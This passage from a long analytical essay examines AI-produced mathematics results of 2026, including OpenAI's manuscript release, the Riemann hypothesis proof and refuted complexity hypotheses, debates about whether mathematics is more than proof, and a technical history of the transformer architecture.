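The 722 manuscripts cover only the top three rows. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's earlier successes in research mathematics an "existence proof". They show that AI can make important contributions, but not how often it will. Estimating that frequency also requires the number of attempts.

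The missing attempts also affect the cost. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published about two months earlier, put the price of the tokens needed to solve ten problems at roughly $2,000, but that covers only the solutions. If each failed attempt in the October trial cost as much as a success, the cost per problem with a published result was nearer $1,000 to $11,000. That is still far less than a mathematician's salary for the same work.

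The 9.3% also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues note that the company gave a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, and a different list of problems could easily account for much of the gap. Any such list includes only problems that someone has stated precisely and written down, so the rate applies only to well-scoped problems.

The model produced apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AIs. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate, so the model did not solve only obscure problems. The rate may be higher because famous problems have large literatures, which give a model more to work with.

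OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction the other two depended on. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

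They counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. In November the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use Lean, put the share of papers with computer-checkable proof code at about 45%. Mathematicians have to read the arguments in the rest.

A success rate of one in eleven is excellent when a proof checker can pick out the successes. In AI research, finding them requires experiments, so the value of such a rate depends on how much time and compute each experiment takes.

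### More than counterexamples

Patel's picture of AI as strongest at tasks like finding counterexamples fits the October release less well than the unit distance result. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. Most of the others are general proofs, which settle a statement about infinitely many cases at once. (The categories overlap a little. The unit distance result is both a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture and an improved lower bound.)

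One of the proofs concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros anywhere in the strip except in a narrowing sliver at the edge.

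In a 199-page paper with a Lean certificate, the model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. It also implies that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving this much without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the full hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

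OpenAI states that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it was not a three-hour job. The result fits the idea of recombination fairly well. The paper proves a new sieve (a tool for counting the numbers left after a series of exclusions) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

Another result concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists for whole-number solutions. The question stayed open for fractions because the natural approach required a suitable formula to single out the whole numbers among the fractions, and nobody could find one. The model proved, without needing such a formula, that no procedure exists for fractions either.

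The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release, one about elliptic curves and one in the theory of modular forms. The model did more than match a problem to a known tool, because it also produced these supporting results. Building on new results also makes errors more damaging, as the withdrawn papers show, because one wrong sign can invalidate everything that depends on it.

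### Two hardness hypotheses refuted

Also in October, an Anthropic model overturned two basic assumptions of theoretical computer science about how fast a computer can solve two simple problems. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents the result.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The list −8, −1, 3, 5, 9 does, for example, because −8 + 3 + 5 = 0. The method taught in algorithms courses takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the length of the shortest route between every pair of n places in a network, and the classical methods take about n³ steps. After decades in which nobody reduced either exponent, researchers adopted the hypothesis that neither can be reduced.

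A reduction from problem A to problem B is a way to turn any fast method for B into a fast method for A. So if A has no fast method, B can't have one either. Researchers used reductions from 3SUM and APSP to argue that many other problems were hard, including determining whether each link in a sparse network belongs to a triangle.

Claude found a faster algorithm for a lopsided version of the triangle problem, in which one of three groups of points is much smaller than the other two. Existing reductions, used in the opposite direction from the one their inventors intended, then gave faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. The exponent in the running time fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

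The method comes down to computing only some entries of the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). The first matrix has N rows and D columns, and the second has D rows and N columns, with D much smaller than N. Their product has N² entries, and the method needs N²/√D of them.

| Method | Approximate number of steps |
| --- | --- |
| Compute each wanted entry separately | N²√D |
| Compute the whole product with a fast algorithm | slightly more than N² |
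| Claude's method | N²/D^0.063 |

Claude's method takes fewer steps than writing down the full product would. It starts from an algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on an algebraic identity of Arnold Schönhage's, and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. The sparse structure of Schönhage's identity makes this possible, whereas it would not work well with most fast matrix multiplication algorithms.

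Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried the same kind of approach with other identities and failed. Wood's explanation is less convincing here because these two leading experts had paid attention to the problem, and in roughly the right direction. They lacked the right identity, which had been in print for more than forty years. They later simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm, and Claude verified the main results in Lean.

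The practical gain is negligible. The improvement for 3SUM divides the number of steps by n^0.0008, a reduction of less than 2% for a list of a billion numbers. Halving the work would require a list whose length is a 377-digit number. For shortest paths among a million places, the reduction is about 0.7%. These figures ignore the overhead of a more complicated algorithm, which would probably outweigh such small gains.

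The theoretical gain is still large because, under the hypotheses, no improvement in the exponent was possible. The new method also speeds up solutions to many other problems, including comparing tree-like structures such as folded RNA. A related hypothesis about logical satisfiability, on which much of the field also depends, has not been refuted.

The comparison with AI research is weaker here than it must be for Patel's argument to work. Any exponent below 2 is enough for a theorem of this kind, but an AI laboratory would gain nothing from a training method that helps only at sizes nobody will ever reach. These two results provide no evidence about whether AIs that are good at finding some improvement can also find one that is big enough.

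### How far persistence goes

Patel says that two years ago he asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why language models didn't use their knowledge of so many fields to connect ideas and make discoveries. He now thinks they do, and calls it "search-and-match discovery". The phrase covers both knowing a great deal and trying many things. A proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of the nine who commented on the unit distance proof, helps separate the two.

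Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest string of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits (yes-or-no choices), an expert without them could try all 2^k possible strings. The total effort is roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to complete the proof with the right hints.

For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which is surprising advice but only one bit of information. Further hints would be to generalise the Gaussian integers and to let the degree of the number field grow while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the whole string of hints is fairly short. Larry Guth and Nets Katz solved a closely related problem about how many different distances n dots must produce. He thinks their solution would have required a much longer string, because it used several surprising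 ideas with no obvious connection to the question.

On this measure, broad knowledge shortens the string, since nobody needs a hint about something they already know. Persistence helps too, but each additional bit doubles the number of strings to try, so a thousand times as many attempts make up for only about ten missing bits. Running more agents is therefore a good way to find proofs that need one or two unexpected turns, but it takes far more compute to find proofs that need a dozen. Unless models also get better at judging which turns are promising, extra compute will stop helping fairly quickly.

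AI systems do seem to be getting better. Gowers at first thought the May result was a proof of Erdős's conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, which he could more easily imagine a machine finding without deep insight. Less than five months later, counterexamples made up only a fifth of OpenAI's release. The 199 pages on the zeta function aren't conclusive, because a long proof may still need few hints. But Gowers bet in May that progress would continue, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than they had looked.

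Daniel Litt, who also commented on the May proof, points to a different limit. In his field, arithmetic geometry, many people work on long research programmes rather than separate problems, and well-known questions usually need new theory rather than a clever argument. AI had made hardly any difference there when he wrote, though he did not expect that to last. He also noted that a mathematician chooses a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas AI's best work had come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. That approach requires a list that someone has already written.

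## Proving theorems and asking questions: what mathematicians want and what AI laboratories want

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), Toby Ord accepts that AI has begun to automate proof. But he thinks important parts of mathematics would remain even if AI did all of it, far better and more cheaply than any person. People wrote the lists of open problems that AI now works through, and Ord thinks finding such problems is deeper work than solving them. Patel calls the essay great and quotes it, but argues that AI research is different.

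### The work above proof

Ord describes mathematics as several kinds of work, which machines have been taking over one at a time:

| Kind of work | How far machines have taken it over |
| --- | --- |
| Numerical calculation | Completely, during the twentieth century |
| Manipulating formulas | Largely, over the past 40 years, with programs such as Mathematica |
| Proof | Now under way |
| Asking the right questions | Very little evidence either way |
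| Opening new fields | Very little evidence that AI can do it |

Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on calculation, and people now think of its automation as a release from drudgery.

Asking good questions is hard because the number of possible statements grows exponentially with their length. With 50 symbols, one can write about 10¹³⁶ different lines of 80 characters. Even if only one line in 10³⁰ means anything, that leaves 10¹⁰⁶ statements, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe. Ord concludes that a machine able to prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burnt out. Being able to judge how interesting a question is wouldn't be enough either, because there is no time to judge them all. Mathematicians somehow find good questions while looking at only a tiny fraction of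 the bad ones.

Ord also tries to measure how much of the work goes into asking the question. A yes-or-no question and its answer together make a theorem, and the answer is one bit, so the question contains all but one bit of the theorem. This calculation shows less than it seems to, because it leaves out the proof. The first complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis took 17 million lines, although the hypothesis can be stated in one.

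He doesn't claim that AI can't ask good questions. The skill is hard to measure because nobody has a good benchmark for it, and without one, developers have no reward to train on. A model would have to pick up the skill by accident, from reading mathematics or from learning to prove things.

Ord ranks the founding of new fields highest. Probability theory dates from the seventeenth century, though people could have invented it in antiquity. He thinks the nineteenth-century ideas of curved space, more than three dimensions and fractals need so little background that someone could have explained them to Euclid in an afternoon, drawing in the sand. Yet people took two thousand years to think of them. The delay suggests that people are not very good at founding fields, and that a system only slightly better might find a great deal.

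A report by the mathematician-blogger dynomight fits Ord's picture of proof as only part of the job. Dynomight estimates that AI has raised productivity by about 50%, although individual steps that used to take hours now take minutes. If the gain is all time saved, the same work now takes two thirds as long. In that case, the steps that AI made almost instant were only about a third of the work, and making them even faster would hardly help.

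### What a solved problem is for

On 11 September 2026, shortly after the Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (2026) says it reflects many mathematicians' growing alarm. The statement had over 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

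The medallists accept that AI can now solve important open problems. They object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, according to the Chinese news report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026). Mathematicians solve problems to reach understanding, and they treat solutions as a proxy for it. A famous problem usually stays unsolved until somebody has a new insight, so a solution used to be good evidence of one. Other people would then explain the idea in talks, simplify it and eventually put it in textbooks. The medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. They also worry about students, whose supervisors give them problems largely to help them develop as researchers.

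*Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) similarly argues that open problems are prestigious because solving one is the easiest way to verify that somebody has done something new and interesting.

Gowers, a Fields medallist, chose not to sign the letter, but he tells a story that shows how an unsolved problem can be useful to someone who fails to solve it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He began by looking at the differences between consecutive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. These numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6 and 6. He noticed that taking repeated differences of nth powers always leads to a constant equal to n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He didn't prove the theorem, but he learned a lot from trying.

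The medallists' view of their subject is older than AI. Bessis opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with a remark by Bill Thurston, a 1982 Fields medallist, that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls what machines now produce the residue of mathematical work. He argues that, in the economics of the field, this residue was mistaken for the product long before anyone trained a model. If so, AI companies have adopted a measure that mathematicians were already applying to their own work.

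Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts that their objections would become less convincing over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians have got used to computer-assisted proofs, and to a classification of finite simple groups that fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. It may take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces, which he doesn't consider a defect. He could well be right about the long run, but in the meantime the number of problems solved has become a poor guide to how much anybody understands.

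### The Riemann hypothesis

Ord wrote his essay two weeks before the Navier–Stokes result and three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had expected to be a much harder test. In March 2026 Tao told Patel that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure that proving it requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Williams (2026) quotes this remark in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* and reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof.

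Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that dozens of people had compiled the code within a day. By then, several independently written proof checkers had also accepted it. Experts had already written and vetted a formal version of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so nobody had to worry that Alpöge had formalised the wrong statement.

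According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the argument has one very hard step. This step shows that a certain weighted sum of the primes' deviations from their predicted density never rises above about x^(1/2+9ε), for any small ε, throughout certain long ranges of x. A range that starts at 10,000 runs to a million, and such ranges occur arbitrarily far out. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the centre line would have an effect in these ranges that the bound rules out. The function's symmetry then excludes zeros on the left as well.

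Alpöge and Claude got the bound by adapting a method that Stepanov had used on an easier version of the hypothesis, for function fields. The method relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function equals zero at a point. For example, (x−1)³ equals zero three times over at x = 1. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Claude suggested imitating differentiation with a chain of theta lifts, a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. A sum over numbers up to X requires about √X lifts in a row, so a sum up to a million requires about a thousand. Alpöge writes that this would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

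Alpöge describes the Fourier-analytic ideas that started the argument, in a simplified setting, as new. It is much less clear whether they amount to new theory. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it will give mathematicians new ideas to use elsewhere.

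*An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by Tony Zador, a scientist who is not a mathematician, tries to measure the proof's breadth by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof is spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps join two different fields. Both figures are the highest among the five proofs, one of which is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The numbers are rough because Zador sorted the files automatically by name, but they support the second of Tao's two possibilities, a new connection between existing areas. Zador writes that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

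Mathematicians are still far from understanding the proof. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's (2026) 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reduces the hard step to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright. Alpöge expects the proof to be massively simplified, and a shortened Lean proof appeared within five days.

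### A counterexample in infinitely many dimensions

The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, rules that turn vectors into vectors and respect addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. In two or more finite dimensions, with complex numbers, every operator has an invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space, because there is always some direction in which it only multiplies vectors by a number. In infinitely many dimensions, an operator can lack such a direction and still have an invariant subspace of this kind. For example, the operator that turns the sequence (a, b, c, …) into (0, a, b, c, …) has no such direction, but the sequences that begin with zero form an invariant subspace. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles,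 has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, found by an internal Claude model. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an operator made of stacked blocks that shift vectors along, and reports that three proof checkers accepted the Lean version.

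This result looks less like new theory than the Riemann proof does. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class in which vectors have lengths but not necessarily angles, so they knew what kind of object to look for. It is too early to tell whether the construction contains an idea that will grow into a theory.

### Questions inside a proof

Neither result directly contradicts Ord. People had already posed both problems (Riemann posed his in 1859), so Claude did not have to find them. Alpöge also writes that he chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and guided Claude to the right setting before it left him behind.

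The results weaken a conclusion one might draw from Ord's essay, that an AI unable to found new fields would get stuck on the deepest problems. The Riemann hypothesis was the standard example of a problem thought to need new mathematics, and it seems to have been solved with a very large combination of existing mathematics.

They also make Ord's distinction between proving and asking less clear. Anyone who proves a long theorem has to decide which smaller statements to prove on the way. Rubinstein's check of the Riemann proof covered nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate statements, including those from Mathlib. Finding useful statements among the exponentially many useless ones is close to the ability Ord says AI has not demonstrated. But a statement inside a proof can be judged by whether it helps to reach the goal, while a question that opens a new subject has no such obvious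 test and may look pointless for decades.

A result from August 2026 comes closer to what Ord has in mind. Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but along the way it proved something else about the zeta function, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Recognising that an accidental result was worth publishing takes some judgement about what mathematicians find interesting. However, one case is weak evidence, and inventing probability theory would be a much larger achievement.

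### Patel's reply

Patel answers Ord in two steps. He first argues that if AI cannot ask powerful questions or find profound new fields, then it solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. The Riemann proof strengthens this point. But the Navier–Stokes effort didn't show that such abilities are unnecessary, because people had already done that work. Fefferman had written the precise question, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had thought of using an outside force.

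Patel's second step is more important. He agrees with the medallists that mathematicians prove theorems to extend human understanding, and that inventing topology or group theory matters far more than settling the unit distance conjecture. But he says the priorities are exactly reversed in AI research. Laboratories want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and the last decade and a half of progress in deep learning has required little new theory.

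The difference is real, since a mathematician with an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have the answer but very little of what she wanted. A laboratory would get nearly everything it wanted from a training method that halved its costs, even if nobody understood why it worked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. That matters to anyone trying to learn from the written proof. The equivalent in AI research would be a method that works for a different reason from the one its inventors give, and this would bother a laboratory only if the method later failed on a larger model.

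Ord draws a parallel with experimental science, where he says much of the work lies in finding hypotheses worth testing, which most accounts of the scientific method neglect. His essay isn't about AI research, but that field is largely experimental, so its researchers face the same difficulty even if they never care about theory. Ord is also sceptical of Patel's wider forecast. In July 2026 he told Rob Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he did not rule it out.

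### Problems without an agreed test

Whether AI progress needs new questions depends partly on how laboratories can close the gaps in sample efficiency and on-the-job learning that Patel described before he changed his mind. Everyone in the field can name these problems, but it is less clear what would count as solving them.

Sample efficiency is the easier of the two to turn into a well-scoped problem, at least for pretraining. In the Chinchilla formula, the error due to limited data is B/D^β, where D is the amount of text. The Chinchilla estimate of β is about 0.28, so halving this error takes about 12 times as much text (2^(1/0.28)). If β were twice as large, it would take only about 3.5 times as much. A laboratory could ask its agents to find a training method with a larger β, and check each proposal by training models on different amounts of text.

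A model that succeeded at this might still not learn as people do. A programmer picks up a new language quickly by drawing on what she already knows, which is a different skill from learning to predict text from scratch. A test could count how many examples a model needs before it can write programs in an unfamiliar language. But developers could train the model on hundreds of invented languages, and a better score might then mean only that the test language was no longer very unfamiliar. Patel's proposal to measure how quickly an AI masters a new video game has the same weakness.

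Learning on the job is harder to score. Employees often get late, vague feedback, and much of what they learn is specific to one company. A laboratory that tested a learning method on real jobs might wait months for each result. It could use short, simulated jobs instead, but someone would have to decide which features of real work to keep, and a bad choice would leave thousands of agents working toward the wrong goal.

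With these problems, unlike Ord's examples, people already know roughly what they want, but that may not be enough. Gamblers wanted to know the fair price of a bet long before they could use probability theory to state the question precisely. Learning on the job may likewise need a concept nobody has yet, in which case a laboratory would need some theory after all.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that faster engineering changes the nature of the models. Patel's own calculation from June partly supports him. Cheaper training allows larger models, but size alone closes only a small part of the gap in sample efficiency, so closing the rest requires a different way of learning. Patel's follow-up partly answers this doubt. If models can do AI research despite their weak learning, they could look for the better method themselves. Like the transformer, that method might prove useful far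 beyond the problem it was meant for.

People could also keep supplying the questions. A laboratory might need only a few well-formulated questions a year, each of which would keep its agents busy for months. As in dynomight's case, the share of the work that people keep limits the speed-up. If they keep a tenth, research can go at most ten times as fast. Patel expects a single year of progress to match the six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6. That would require a sixfold speed-up, so people could keep at most about a sixth of the work, and less if the agents' share still takes time. This estimate leaves out the computing power that laboratories added during those six years, which faster research would not supply.

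## The transformer: could it have been invented two years earlier?

Patel's historical example of what AI research rewards is the transformer, which eight researchers, most of them at Google, published in June 2017. He credits his friend Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, with the argument that people could have invented it two years earlier. Douglas has a long-unfinished blog post about this argument.

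Many researchers before 2017 had already seen that attention, the transformer's central mechanism, could make training more parallel and carry information across longer texts. A persistent searcher who knew the literature, the argument goes, might therefore have invented the transformer sooner. This would have meant recombining existing ideas, as the unit distance counterexample did. It would not have required a new question, since researchers already wanted better translations and faster training.

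### Reading one word at a time

Before 2017 the leading systems for processing language were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it, a list of numbers known as the hidden state. At each word, it computes a new state from the previous state and the new word:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the t-th word, written as a list of numbers, h_t is the state after reading it, and F is a function whose parameters training adjusts. The network needs h₁ to compute h₂, and h₂ to compute h₃, so a text of a thousand words takes a thousand steps in sequence. Graphics processors (GPUs) are poorly suited to this because they get their speed from doing thousands of calculations at once. Researchers could process several texts side by side, but long texts soon fill the chip's memory.

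Recurrent networks also tend to lose information, because anything the network needs from the first word has to survive every later update. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber reduced this problem with the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that was still standard twenty years later. Its gates control what the state keeps and discards.

For translation, researchers joined two recurrent networks, an encoder that read the English sentence and a decoder that wrote the German one. In a common early version, the decoder received only the encoder's final state, so one list of numbers had to hold the whole sentence. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio gave the decoder access to the encoder's states for all the English words. Before writing each German word, their decoder computed a weight for every English word and took a weighted average of the states.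 This method, called attention, helped a great deal with long sentences, but both networks were still recurrent, so training was still sequential.

### How attention works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. Their network computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for every word by multiplying the word's own vector by three tables of numbers learned in training. The query represents the kind of information that is relevant to the word, the key represents the kind it can supply, and the value is the information itself. The network then computes:

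Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Q, K, V | Tables holding the queries, keys and values, with one row for each word |
| Kᵀ | The table K with its rows and columns swapped |
| QKᵀ | The score of every query against every key: multiply matching entries and add up the results |
| d | The number of entries in each query and key |
| softmax | A function that turns each row of scores into positive weights adding up to 1 |

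Suppose the network is updating its vector for "itself" in "dog hurt itself", and the query for that word is (2, 1, 0, 0), using invented numbers. The query has four entries, so √d is 2.

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| itself | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

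The score for "dog" is 2×2 + 1×0 + 0×1 + 0×0 = 4. To get the weights, softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each scaled score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each of these numbers by their total, 11.11. The result is the weighted sum of the values, 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 10) + 0.09 × (0, 0) = (6.7, 2.4). It consists mostly of information from "dog", the word that "itself" refers to.

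The calculations for "dog" and "hurt" don't depend on this result, so a GPU can do all three at the same time. The number of sequential steps in a layer is the same for three words as for a thousand, and information can pass between any two words directly. Attention also takes less computation than recurrence for short texts. If a text has n words and each word's vector has m entries, an attention layer takes about n²m operations and a recurrent layer about nm². With vectors of 512 entries, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a 50-word sentence, but more once the text is longer than 512 words.

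The division by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. When the entries of two vectors are random with a typical size of 1, their score has a typical size of √d, which is 8 for the 64-entry vectors in the 2017 design. Since e⁸ is about 3,000, softmax without the division would often give nearly all the weight to one word. Small changes to the parameters would then barely affect the output, and training would slow down.

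Attention also ignores word order. Without some correction, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same vectors for the same words. The transformer therefore adds a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector, with a different pattern for each position.

The parallelism helps mainly in training, when the network has the whole correct translation and can predict all of its words at once, with a mask that hides the later words from each prediction. Once trained, the model still produces one word at a time.

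### The ingredients and their dates

Most of the parts already existed:

| Date | Ingredient | What it contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2014 | Attention added to a recurrent translation network | Direct access to every word of the original sentence |
| 2015 | Memory networks that apply attention repeatedly | Several rounds of attention without reading word by word |
| December 2015 | Residual connections | Adding a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train |
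| January 2016 | Self-attention combined with an LSTM | Attention between the words of a single text |
| June 2016 | Attention without a recurrent network | Evidence that a task can be done well without recurrence |
| July 2016 | Layer normalization | Rescaling the numbers in each layer so that training stays stable |
| June 2017 | The transformer | A complete translation system with neither recurrence nor convolution |

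The attention-only model of June 2016, by Ankur Parikh and three colleagues at Google, judged whether one sentence follows from another. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, then proposed replacing recurrence with attention in general and started the work that led to the transformer. Noam Shazeer contributed the division by √d, the version of the position signal that needs no training, and multi-head attention. In multi-head attention, each layer runs eight smaller attention calculations side by side, each with its own learned tables. One can connect a pronoun to its noun while another connects a verb to its object.

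The finished design had six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder. Each layer combined attention with a small ordinary network that processed each word separately. Residual connections and layer normalization were applied around each of these parts.

Vaswani and colleagues tested it on translation using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a machine's translation overlaps with human ones. They estimated the training cost in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. These are the results for English to German:

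| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's recurrent system (2016) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Convolutional system (2017) | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Best earlier single model (2017) | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Best earlier group of models combined | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base version | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big version | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

After 12 hours of training on one machine with eight GPUs, the base version beat the best earlier single model with a sixth as much compute. The big version trained for three and a half days and scored 41.8 on English-to-French translation (one passage in the paper gives 41.0), compared with 40.56 for the best earlier single model.

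### Could a search have found it in 2015?

In June 2015, two years before the transformer, attention existed, but residual connections, layer normalization and attention without recurrence did not. The last of the three to appear was published in July 2016, so someone who only combined published parts could have arrived at this design about eleven months early. Rough substitutes were available in mid-2015, since highway networks had shortcuts similar to residual connections and batch normalization did a job similar to layer normalization. A transformer built from them might have worked, but its inventor would have had to do more than combine existing parts. Two years therefore looks somewhat generous, but Patel's argument would still hold if the figure were one year, because a search that runs day and night could do a lot in eleven months.

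The problem was well-scoped. Researchers knew that sequential processing was slowing them down, and several groups were already trying to eliminate it, mostly with convolutional networks, which process a text through small sliding windows. They could score every attempt on the translation benchmark. A searcher in 2015 would have had an easier target, because all the earlier systems the transformer was compared with date from 2016 or 2017.

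A searcher would not have needed to get every detail right either. Vaswani and colleagues trained 18 variants of their base model and compared them on a separate set of sentences. Using one attention calculation per layer instead of eight lowered the BLEU score by 0.9 points. Leaving out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorise its examples, lowered it by 1.2. Replacing the sine and cosine patterns with learned ones made almost no difference. An incomplete transformer would still have looked promising, and the searcher could have improved it piece by piece. However, all 18 variants had residual connections and layer normalization, so the results don't show how much worse the network does without them.

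Better hardware made training more convenient, but a well-funded laboratory could have afforded to train the transformer on older GPUs in 2015. The eight GPUs used were P100s, which went on sale in 2016. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that a P100 performs 9.5 trillion operations per second, compared with 3.7 trillion for the K40, which had been available since 2013. On eight K40s, the base model would have taken about 31 hours to train instead of 12, and the big one about nine days instead of three and a half.

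Hindsight is a more serious problem for the argument, because we see only the combination that worked. Suppose a searcher in 2015 had a list of ten promising components and could include or leave out each one. That makes 1,024 possible networks. At 31 hours per network, fifty machines could train them all in less than a month. With fifteen components, the same machines would need more than two years. The real list was even longer and included convolutional networks, memory networks, compressed LSTMs and networks that used only some of their parts for each word, most of which came in several versions. Feedback from partial successes and a good sense of what to try would have shortened the search. But we can't tell from one success how many equally reasonable combinations would have failed, just as we can't tell OpenAI's success rate from its solved problems alone.

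Good engineering mattered too. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez replaced the team's original code with a new software library, which the team credits with "greatly improving results". Someone with the right idea but worse code might have tried it in 2015, seen a mediocre score and given up. This supports Patel's argument, since coding agents can now implement an idea several times and look for the fault if the results are poor.

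### Gains that grow with compute

The translation results understate how useful the transformer turned out to be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs at predicting text. It measured the compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. For example, a transformer that needs a tenth of an LSTM's compute has a gain of 10.

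They trained small models of both kinds, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and found that the gain was not a fixed number:

| Level of performance or compute | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
| --- | --- |
| Low performance, which a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9 |
| Higher performance | 29 |
| Compute typical of notable models in 2017 | about 77 |
| Compute typical of notable models in 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | 352 |

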